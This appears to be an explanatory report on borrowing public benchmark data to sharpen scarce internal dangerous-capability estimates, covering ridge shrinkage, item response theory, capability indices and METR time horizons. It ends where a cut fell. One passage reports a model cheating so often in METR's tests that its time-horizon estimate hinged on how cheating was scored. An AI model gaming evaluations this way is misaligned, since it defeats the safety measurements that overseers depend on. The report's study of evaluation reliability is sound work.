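# Shrinking internal dangerous-capability estimates toward public benchmark results: when it reduces error and when it biases

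## Why internal tests are few and what borrowing could add

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out AI research with little human help. Developers run these evaluations to decide which safeguards a new model needs. The most realistic tests are slow and expensive, so a developer may have only a few dozen results on the capability it worries about. Results for other models are plentiful on public benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models.

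Statisticians often face the same imbalance, and one solution is to borrow, which means moving the noisy estimate from the small dataset part of the way toward a value fitted on the large one. This lowers the error if the two datasets measure nearly the same thing. If they don't, it adds a bias that more public data won't remove. If that bias makes the estimate of a dangerous capability too low, a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs.

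### What the tests are and who runs them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry body's account of how its member companies test models, describes several kinds of assessment that differ mainly in how closely they approximate real harm. The least demanding kind compares a new model with older ones on benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer may stop testing there. A more demanding kind tests a "bottleneck", a skill that experts think an attacker must master to succeed, such as laboratory technique. The most realistic kind simulates a large part of an attack. In biology, testers might recruit novices, give some of them access to the model, and measure how much more often those novices complete a harmless stand-in for the real procedure than the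 others do. In cybersecurity, testers might check whether the model can find and exploit new vulnerabilities in a test environment without guidance.

Developers do much of the dangerous-capability testing themselves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that tie test results to decisions about safeguards. Outside groups also test models. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and works with government bodies including the AI Security Institute in the UK.

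### Why hard tests stay scarce

Somebody has to write each hard task, check that it works, and find out how hard it is for people. For its suite of software tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to make timed attempts, typically about four per task. Even so, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked a valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and had to use an expert's value instead. AI has not yet taken over this work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

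Running the tests also takes time. One METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. The Frontier Model Forum describes realistic simulations, including trials with human participants, as "extremely resource intensive", so running one for every model may not be feasible.

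Nobody can safely or legally test a real biological attack, so testers have to build proxies. Secrecy also limits the available data. METR keeps about 85% of its software tasks private, and developers guard their results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A company with forty internal results therefore usually can't add a competitor's results to them.

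Evidence on automated AI research can be limited even when collecting it requires no laboratory. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

METR summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task. To estimate the horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

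A developer can have a large test suite but very few results that bear on its question. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The model's estimated time horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, and those are the ones that could distinguish a 16-hour model from a 50-hour one.

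The interval is, if anything, too narrow, because METR's calculation treats the human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that METR's intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in those times. METR has since added much longer tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

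More tasks would not have fixed every measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40), excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

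That is already borrowing, done by judgment. The conclusion may well have been right, but a reader can't tell how much weight the outside evidence got, or how poorly that evidence would have had to match the model before the conclusion failed. To use a formula, someone would have to write both down.

### A worked example: bias, variance and shrinkage

In an invented case much simpler than a time horizon, a developer gives its new model 40 internal tasks in some dangerous domain, and the model solves 12. The *internal estimate*, from the developer's own tests alone, is therefore 30%. The developer also has an *outside estimate*, predicted from other models' published results, of 20% with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

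A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a 30% success rate on 40 tasks, that is √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 7.2 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 16% to 44%, so the developer hasn't learned much.

An estimate's **variance** is the square of its standard error. The internal estimate has a variance of about 52.5 (in squared percentage points), and the outside estimate has a variance of 4. More data lowers variance, so using 400 internal tasks instead of 40 would reduce the internal estimate's variance to 5.25.

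**Bias** is the average error that remains however much data comes in. Suppose that what the public results measure is truly 5 points lower than the model's true success rate on the internal tasks, perhaps because the developer used better prompting and tools than the public testers did. Call this difference the *gap*, δ. The outside estimate will then come out 5 points low on average, and a thousand more benchmark results won't change that. The internal estimate has no such bias, provided that the 40 tasks fairly represent the ones that matter and the scoring is sound. (GPT-5.6 Sol is a reminder that the scoring may not be.)

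**Mean squared error** is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it equals variance plus squared bias. With a gap of 5 points, the internal estimate has an error of 52.5 + 0 = 52.5 and the outside estimate has an error of 4 + 25 = 29. The outside estimate is better despite its bias because its variance is much smaller. With a gap of 10 points, its error would be 4 + 100 = 104, about twice that of the internal estimate.

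**Shrinkage** moves the internal estimate only part of the way toward the public one. The *internal weight*, ω, is the share of the combined estimate that comes from the internal data. With ω = 0.5, the combined estimate is 25%. Because the two estimates come from separate data, the variance of the combination is 0.25 × 52.5 + 0.25 × 4, or about 14.1. The bias is half the gap. A gap of 5 points adds 2.5² = 6.25, which brings the mean squared error to about 20.4, lower than that of either original estimate. With a gap of 20 points, it is about 114, more than double the error of the internal data alone, an outcome statisticians call *negative transfer*.

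The developer sees only the 10-point difference between the two estimates, not the true gap. Because the internal estimate has a standard error of 7.2 points, chance could account for much of that difference.

### Ridge regression, and a penalty that went wrong

When statisticians estimate several numbers at once, they often build the shrinkage into the fitting. A regression's coefficients give the change in the predicted outcome for each unit change in a feature of a task, such as its length. The ordinary method picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the data. **Ridge regression** adds a penalty to that sum, equal to the sum of the squared coefficients multiplied by a *penalty strength* λ, so a coefficient ends up large only if that improves the fit by more than it raises the penalty.

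The running example has a single coefficient, the success rate itself. Ordinary least squares estimates it as 12/40 = 30%. Ridge estimates it as 12/(40 + λ), so λ = 10 gives 12/50 = 24%, as if the developer had added ten failed tasks to the data. Ordinary ridge pulls the estimate toward zero, which is a strange target for a dangerous capability because it amounts to assuming that the model can't do the task at all. *Distance-based transfer learning* keeps the penalty but penalizes distance from the outside coefficients instead of distance from zero.

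The choice of shrinkage target has already caused errors in AI evaluation. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake that affected its time horizons until March 3. The fitting code applied a ridge-type penalty to the slope of each model's curve, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The penalty pulled the slopes toward zero, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% time horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

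The METR researcher then tried pulling each slope toward the average slope across models. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and they were best when every model had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian replicated the advantage of a shared slope in their own reanalysis. This is evidence that borrowing across models can help with AI evaluation data, at least when the target is sensible. But it covers only the slope, which describes the shape of the curve. The shared-slope fit still estimates each model's overall level of ability separately. A safety threshold depends mostly on that level, which is also where a new model is most likely to differ from its predecessors.

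### If the tasks are not independent

The standard error of 7.2 points is correct only if task results are independent, given the overall success rate. Real test suites don't meet this condition. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption in METR's basic model "certainly wrong". METR accounts for this by resampling whole families when it computes its confidence intervals.

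Suppose the 40 tasks in the example came in ten families of four, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same family. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9. The standard error rises from 7.2 to about 10 points, and the 40 tasks provide only as much information as 21 independent ones.

Running the same tasks again is of limited help, because it gives a more precise result for each task but doesn't show how the model would do on tasks that nobody has written. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

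The example treats tasks as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. If tasks are correlated, the internal estimate is noisier than in the example, which makes borrowing look more attractive. But the outside estimate needs the same correction, and its 2-point uncertainty would be far too small if most of the public scores came from closely related models or overlapping benchmarks.

### What is established and what is proposed

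Distance-based transfer learning comes from statistics, and applying it to a developer's dangerous-capability results is a proposal. *Guiding adaptive shrinkage by co-data to improve regression-based prediction and feature selection* (2024) traces one version, "targeted ridge", to Boonstra and colleagues, who in 2013 shrank coefficients toward those from a similar prediction problem. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Small Sample Trial Data* (2025) uses much the same set-up in medical statistics, pairing a small internal dataset with a larger external one. The simulations in *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) vary the distance between the outside coefficients and the true ones, and show a switch from helpful to negative transfer, where borrowing makes the estimates worse.

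Anthropic publishes a capability index that comes close to this kind of borrowing. It gives each model a single score inferred from results on many benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the index follows the method of the public Epoch Capabilities Index and adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. It therefore combines internal and public results, but into a general score, and does not pull an estimate of one dangerous capability toward an outside value. The index can also run short of data. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 at earlier launches.

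Others have predicted METR's results from outside data alone. Before METR had measured Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted time horizons to aggregate capability scores and predicted about 16 hours. METR later estimated at least 16. This agreement is limited evidence for the method, because the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours would also have been compatible with a prediction of 10 or 50 hours. The close fit behind the prediction (an R² of 0.977, where 1 is perfect, on 14 models) is limited evidence too, because time horizons and capability scores have both risen steadily with each generation of models, and two rising series will usually be strongly correlated.

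## Choosing the outside source and putting results on one scale

The worked example assumed an outside estimate of 20%. A real developer has to build that number, and must first decide what to estimate. It could be a single success rate on one test suite, or a set of coefficients describing how success depends on a task's features or on a model's public benchmark scores.

### A success rate or a set of coefficients

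In a regression, each row of data is one observation, each column is something known about it, and each column gets a coefficient.

| What to estimate | One row | Columns | What the coefficients mean | Outside data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one suite | One task the model attempted | A constant | The success rate itself | A predicted rate for this model on these tasks |
| Effect of task features | One task the model attempted | A constant, human completion time, need for specialist tools | Success on a reference task, and the change per unit of each feature | Other models' results on tasks with the same features on record |
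| Link from public scores | One model | A constant, public benchmark scores | The rise in the suite result per point of public score | Models with both public scores and results on a comparable suite |

Forty internal task results give forty rows under the first two options but only one under the third, where each row is a whole model. The developer's only other internal rows come from its earlier models tested on the same suite. With six of those, it can't fit many coefficients.

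A developer can combine the first and third options by fitting the third kind of regression on outside models and using it to predict its new model's success rate from that model's public scores. The prediction then serves as the outside estimate for the first option. This is probably the most practical approach for a developer with a few dozen results, but it only works if some outside models have been run on the internal suite or a very similar one.

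Two coefficients must mean the same thing before one is shrunk toward the other. Suppose outside analysts regress success on task length and work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. They measure length as the number of doublings from one minute and find an intercept of 2 and a slope of −0.5. The log-odds are therefore 2 on a one-minute task (88% success) and fall by 0.5 with each doubling. The developer measures doublings from one hour instead, so its intercept describes a one-hour task. An hour is 5.9 doublings of a minute, so the outside fit gives log-odds of 2 − 0.5 × 5.9 = −0.95 for that task, or 28% success. If the developer shrinks its intercept toward 2, it pulls its estimate for one-hour tasks toward 88% instead of the 28% that the outside fit gives.

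Converting the units fixes that. A mismatch in the other columns is harder to spot. If the outside regression has a column for specialist tools and the internal one doesn't, the internal length coefficient includes part of the effect of tools, because longer tasks tend to need more of them. Both analysts would still call their number "the effect of length". Testers may also define the outcome differently. One may count a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, while another allows only one attempt.

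### Item response theory

Public benchmarks vary so much in difficulty that raw percentages from different ones aren't comparable. **Item response theory** handles this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

The usual version has three kinds of unknown. Each model has an ability C. Each item, which can be a single question or a whole benchmark, has a difficulty D on the same scale, and a slope α that sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. The expected score is

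P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the score is 50%. Equivalently, the log-odds of success are α(C − D).

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on its scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ability of 150, the log-odds on ARC-AGI are 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)), or 72%. The same model should score 59% on WeirdML. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

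A benchmark whose scores rise steeply with ability separates models well only near its own difficulty. A model 20 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty has an expected score of 98.5%, and one more point of ability adds only 0.3 percentage points, a difference that scoring noise would hide.

The running example fits on this scale if the 40 internal tasks all have a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 (both invented). A success rate of 30% is log-odds of −0.85, which puts the model's ability at 151.5. The outside estimate of 20% corresponds to 146.1. The standard error of the internal estimate is 1/√(40 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.345 in log-odds, or about 3.5 points of ability, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 145 to 158. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so the interval from 40 tasks is about as wide as a year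 of progress at the frontier.

Shrinking on the percentage scale and on the log-odds scale gives nearly the same result in this example, since halfway between 20% and 30% is 25% on the first and 24.7% on the second. The choice matters a lot when successes are rare. Halfway between 1% and 20% is 10.5% in percentages but only 4.8% in log-odds, so a developer with a threshold at 10% would reach opposite conclusions depending on the scale. The developer should therefore pick the scale before it sees the results. Log-odds are also undefined when a model solves nothing, because they require the logarithm of zero. Epoch AI handles a related problem in its fit by moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 to 0.001 or 0.999.

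### How shared benchmarks link separate tests

Item response theory can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other results connect them. Suppose that all slopes are 0.1, and that on Y, the one benchmark they share, a public model P scored 50% and an internal model Q scored 73%. These scores are log-odds of 0 and 1, so Q's ability is 10 points above P's. Q also scored 50% on the developer's private suite, Z, so Z's difficulty equals Q's ability. P has never taken Z, but its ability is 10 points below Z's difficulty, so its log-odds there are −1 and its expected score is 27%.

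Without Y, no data connect the two halves. Adding 20 points to both Q's ability and Z's difficulty would not change the fit to the remaining data.

The link also carries errors. Suppose Q would have scored 73% on Y with ordinary tools but scored 80% because of better *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and budget used to bring out what a model can do. Q's estimated ability is then 14 points above P's instead of 10. This raises Z's estimated difficulty by the same 4 points and lowers P's predicted score on Z from 27% to 20%, even though nobody made a mistake on Z itself.

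In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked public results this way for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To keep the links strong enough, they dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Shifting or stretching all the abilities and difficulties together leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

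Their most useful test for choosing an outside source compares how well different measures predict METR's time horizon. They fitted a line from estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the other 40%. Ability predicted the time horizons with an R² of 0.85. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone, a benchmark of hard science questions, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models, where a very high R² is easy to get by luck.

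SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so predicting the average every time would have done better, even though the benchmark tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do. The samples are small, but they suggest that the public benchmark closest in subject to a developer's internal suite may not be the best predictor of results on that suite.

Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is so flat that many difficulty values fit about equally well. Dangerous-capability suites are hard by design, so they probably have the same problem. If a suite's estimated difficulty is too high, the predicted success rate for a new model will be too low, which is unsafe because it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

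They also use average scores per benchmark, whereas standard item response theory uses results on single questions. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the ability estimates. A developer that adds its own suites to such a dataset would likewise give forty tasks more influence by entering them as four benchmarks instead of one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

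Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version of this model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks. It describes the scale as arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

Ho and colleagues fitted their version by least squares. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown (a "prior") and narrows it with the data. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry says one reason for the change is that the uncertainty estimates are better justified.

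The new statistical model already contains some shrinkage. Epoch AI gives the benchmark slopes a common prior and estimates its spread from the data, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one. Abilities and difficulties have wide, flat priors, and nothing pulls an AI model's ability toward that of other models. METR's shared-slope fit for time horizons works in much the same way. A developer who pulls the estimated level toward an outside value adds shrinkage that neither method includes.

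Epoch AI's rules also limit which models the index can cover. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, so one that scores over 90% on nearly everything can't be included until harder benchmarks exist. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain. This is a serious limitation for dangerous capabilities, because a model fine-tuned on virology might have an unremarkable general score, and an outside estimate based on that score would be far too low.

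Even for an ordinary model, uncertainty in the score accounts for much of the standard error that the running example assumed. With a slope of 0.1 and an expected rate of 20%, a one-point change in ability changes the expected rate by about 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which implies a standard error of about one point. The score alone would therefore contribute about 1.5 percentage points to the outside estimate's standard error. To keep the total at 2, all other sources of uncertainty, including the difficulty of the internal suite, could contribute only about 1.3.

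### Observational scaling laws and model families

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Researchers usually fit one by training a series of models of increasing size. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed *observational* scaling laws, which are fitted to published results of existing models instead. They first compress the scores on many benchmarks into a few underlying capabilities. Within a family of models trained in a similar way, each capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They then fit a curve across families that links these capabilities to performance on a harder task. A developer wants something close to this last step, with its internal suite as the harder task.

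Model families convert compute into capability at different rates. Ho and colleagues, whose capability index makes no assumption about compute, measured this separately for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. On their scale, ten times more compute adds about 0.41 units for LLaMA, 0.46 for LLaMA 2 and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. Each figure rests on four models, and they were suspicious of the last one. On these figures, someone who used the LLaMA 2 coefficient as the target for LLaMA 3.1 would overestimate the gain from ten times more compute by 0.18 units, or about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year.

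Later work builds such differences into the model. *Sloth*, by Maia Polo and colleagues (first posted in December 2024), assumes that compute has the same effect on a skill in every model family but gives each family its own starting level. That starting level is an estimate of part of this report's gap δ. If a developer's earlier models all did better on the internal suite than their public scores predicted, the developer can add the typical difference to its outside estimate before shrinking the internal estimate toward it. The correction is less reliable when it is based on few earlier models, and a change in training methods can make it obsolete.

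There is some evidence that model families also differ in which skills they are strong in. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which tests vision. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues also cite Burnham's analysis of much the same data, which found two main dimensions. The first was general ability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", was strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single ability score can't represent the second dimension. Giving each model several ability scores would help, but the developer would need enough results to estimate them all.

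### Anthropic's index: the closest real case

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) describes how the company adapted Epoch AI's code to build its own index. Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch AI's in a single dataset of about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It then fitted all the results together so that internal and public tests would share one scale of difficulty. It treated each configuration of a model, such as with or without written-out reasoning, as a separate model.

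This dataset consists mostly of outside models' results on public benchmarks and Anthropic models' results on internal ones. Only a few evaluations and models connect the two groups, so this is the earlier example with a very small Y. Anthropic calls the link sparse and therefore warns that its scores are "not directly comparable to public ECI scores". A day after publishing, it changed the section's wording to distinguish the two, and it now calls its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

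Scores on Anthropic's index (AECI) and the public index look similar, but the similarity is misleading. OpenAI's o3 has an AECI of 149, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, and scores 147.1 on the public index. Claude Fable 5 scores lower on Anthropic's index, with 161 according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, than on the public one, with 162.5. Some of this may be noise or a difference in settings. But because the differences go in both directions, subtracting a fixed correction won't convert one score into the other.

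Anthropic used the index to check whether its models were improving faster than before, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It took the best configuration of each model that had advanced the company's frontier, fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three recent models marked the break. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points per year for the lowest ratio and from 15.7 to 67.4 for the highest.

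A ratio of slopes suits an index that is only weakly linked to outside results. If an error in the link shifts all of Anthropic's scores by 5 points, both slopes stay the same. If it stretches all the scores by 10%, both slopes grow by 10% and the ratio doesn't change. But when a threshold is set on the *level* of a capability, a 5-point shift moves the estimate by 5 points. A developer who wants to use an index like this as an outside estimate of level therefore needs a much stronger link than Anthropic needed for its ratio.

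Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upward but that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It couldn't establish the second point from the index, so it relied on interviews in which staff attributed the gains to human research. It also argued that the slope reflects help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Staff surveyed by Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, which it estimated would less than double the overall rate of progress. When Anthropic followed up early reports of major contributions by the model, it found them smaller than they first seemed. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

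Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. It also had few benchmarks hard enough to match the model's capability, which widened the error bars. But the ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks or groups of models.

The error bars may still be too narrow. Anthropic computed them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two refits share most of their data. For a plain average of n scores with variance s², the sampling variance is s²/n, but averages of random 80% subsets (drawn without repeats) have a variance of only 0.2 × s²/(0.8n), a quarter as much. Error bars based on those subsets would be half as wide as they should be. An item response model isn't a plain average, but the same effect should apply at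 least roughly, and Anthropic describes no correction for it.

### How later reports used the index

Anthropic kept the index in later system cards, and the card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the index's trajectory. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1, which made it the first Opus model on the steeper Mythos trend line instead of the older one. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 was still reporting that the company's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI.

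Others dispute that reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to Anthropic's decision that it had not crossed the threshold, and cites METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. METR stressed that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), points out that the bend also appears in the public index, so Anthropic's internal benchmarks can't be its only source. OpenAI's models show a similar bend a year earlier, around the time reasoning models arrived, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have had the same speed-up later. An index can therefore agree with public data about the trend without showing what caused it.

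In December the index came up in a debate about which measures to trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies pace their development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stage of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a good research tool but doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. For example, in the figures oaoage reproduces from his reply, GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but their AECI scores are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it.

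Pretraining loss would thus be a poor predictor of a dangerous capability, at least in models whose skills come largely from reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so according to oaoage, only the trends are comparable between companies. A developer therefore could not apply a coefficient fitted on another company's losses to its own losses.

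## The estimator and its error for a single success rate

Once a developer has an outside estimate on the same scale as its internal results, it has to combine the two. In the running example, the outside estimate is a 20% success rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the model solved 12 of 40 internal tasks. Centred ridge regression combines them using a single setting, the penalty strength λ. Choosing λ is hard because the right value depends on the gap δ, which the developer doesn't know.

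### Ridge regression with a different centre

Score each solved task as 1 and each failed task as 0, and write y for a task's score. With the penalty centred on the outside estimate q, the combined estimate is the success rate p that minimises

Σ(y − p)² + λ(p − q)².

This sum is smallest where its slope with respect to p is zero, which means −2Σ(y − p) + 2λ(p − q) = 0. There are 40 scores and they add up to 12, so

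p = (12 + λq) / (40 + λ).

With λ = 10 and q = 0.2, the penalty adds ten imaginary tasks, two of them successes, so the estimate is 14/50 = 28%. Ordinary ridge gives 24% because its ten imaginary tasks include no successes. With λ = 40 the estimate is 20/80 = 25%, halfway between the internal and outside estimates. For n tasks, the internal estimate has weight ω = n/(n + λ). This weight is 1 when λ = 0, so the estimate stays at the internal 30%. As λ goes to infinity, the weight approaches 0 and the estimate approaches the outside 20%.

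Several coefficients need the same steps in matrix form. Let X be a table with one row per internal task and one column per feature, Y the list of scores, β the coefficients to estimate, and w the outside coefficients. The quantity to minimise is

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β − w‖²,

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Setting the slope to zero for every coefficient at once gives (XᵀX + λI)β = XᵀY + λw, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

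β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀY + λw).

This form appears in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (van Wieringen and Binder, 2020). It is ordinary least squares at λ = 0, and β approaches w as λ grows without limit. Any λ above zero makes the matrix invertible, so the method gives a unique estimate even when there are more features than tasks and least squares does not. In that case the internal data can't determine some combinations of the coefficients, and the estimate takes those entirely from w.

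A small case shows the pull at work. Suppose a regression has three features that are uncorrelated and have mean zero and unit variance. The internal data alone give coefficients of (0.8, −0.2, 0.5), and the outside coefficients are (0.5, −0.1, 0.1). Because the features are uncorrelated, each coefficient moves independently of the others. Gu, Han and Duan (2022), in *Robust angle-based transfer learning in high dimensions*, divide the squared error by n before adding the penalty, and on that scale λ = 1 puts every coefficient halfway:

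| Coefficient | Internal | Outside | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The third coefficient moves furthest because its two starting values differ most. Without the division by n, the same result would need λ = n. A developer with 40 tasks could easily copy λ = 1 from a paper that divides by n into software that doesn't. The internal weight would then be 40/41 instead of 1/2, and the estimate would barely shrink toward the public results.

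### Residuals, priors and pass/fail data

There are two other ways to look at the same estimator, and both are useful in practice.

One way to read the estimator is as a correction to the outside estimate. With γ = β − w, minimising the penalised sum is the same as running an ordinary ridge regression, centred on zero, on the residuals Y − Xw, which are the scores minus the outside prediction. In the running example that prediction is 0.2 for every task, so the 12 solved tasks have residuals of 0.8 and the 28 failed tasks have residuals of −0.2. These add up to 9.6 − 5.6 = 4. With λ = 40, ridge estimates the correction as 4/80 = 0.05, and adding back the 0.2 gives 25% again.

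Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 4* that this form treats the outside model as a black box. It requires only a prediction for each task, so the outside model doesn't have to be linear and the developer doesn't have to see its coefficients. A developer could take predictions from the S-shaped curves of item response theory, subtract them from its own results, and fit the differences with standard ridge software.

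In the other, Bayesian reading, the centred ridge estimate is the posterior mean when each coefficient has a normal prior with its mean at the outside value and a variance of σ²/λ, where σ² is the variance of a single result around its prediction. For a success rate of 30%, σ² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With λ = 40, the prior's standard deviation is √(0.21/40), or 7.2 percentage points. A developer who chooses λ = 40 is therefore acting as if it believed, before running any internal tests, that the true rate had about a two-in-three chance of being within 7.2 points of the outside value, 20%. For λ = 10, the figure is 14.5 points. Converting λ to a range in this way is a good check on the penalty strength, because people who know the model are more likely to have opinions about the range than about λ.

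The prior has to be wide enough to cover both the outside estimate's sampling error and the gap. If the developer sets the width using only the published standard error of 2 points, λ is 0.21/0.0004 = 525 and the 40 internal tasks get 7% of the weight, which is right if the gap is exactly zero.

Squared error is also a slightly awkward fit for tasks with pass/fail results. Once the regression includes task features, a straight line can predict success rates below 0 or above 1. Van Wieringen and Binder handle this with a logistic version, which keeps the penalty but replaces the squared error with the log-likelihood and works in log-odds. There is no closed form, so the computer solves a series of weighted ridge regressions until the answer settles. For a single rate it settles where

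12 − 40p = λ(θ − θ₀),

with θ the log-odds of p and θ₀ the log-odds of the outside estimate. Landing halfway between the two estimates in log-odds, at 24.7%, takes λ of about 8 instead of 40, because the penalty now measures distance in different units.

The logistic version also gives a usable estimate when a model fails every task, where the internal log-odds alone are undefined. With λ = 8 and no successes on 40 tasks, the estimate is about 12%, which may not be sensible. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 40 independent tasks about once in 7,500 tries, so the internal results are strong evidence of a gap between the two sources. But λ stays at 8, because a fixed penalty doesn't weaken when the sources disagree.

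### Where the method comes from

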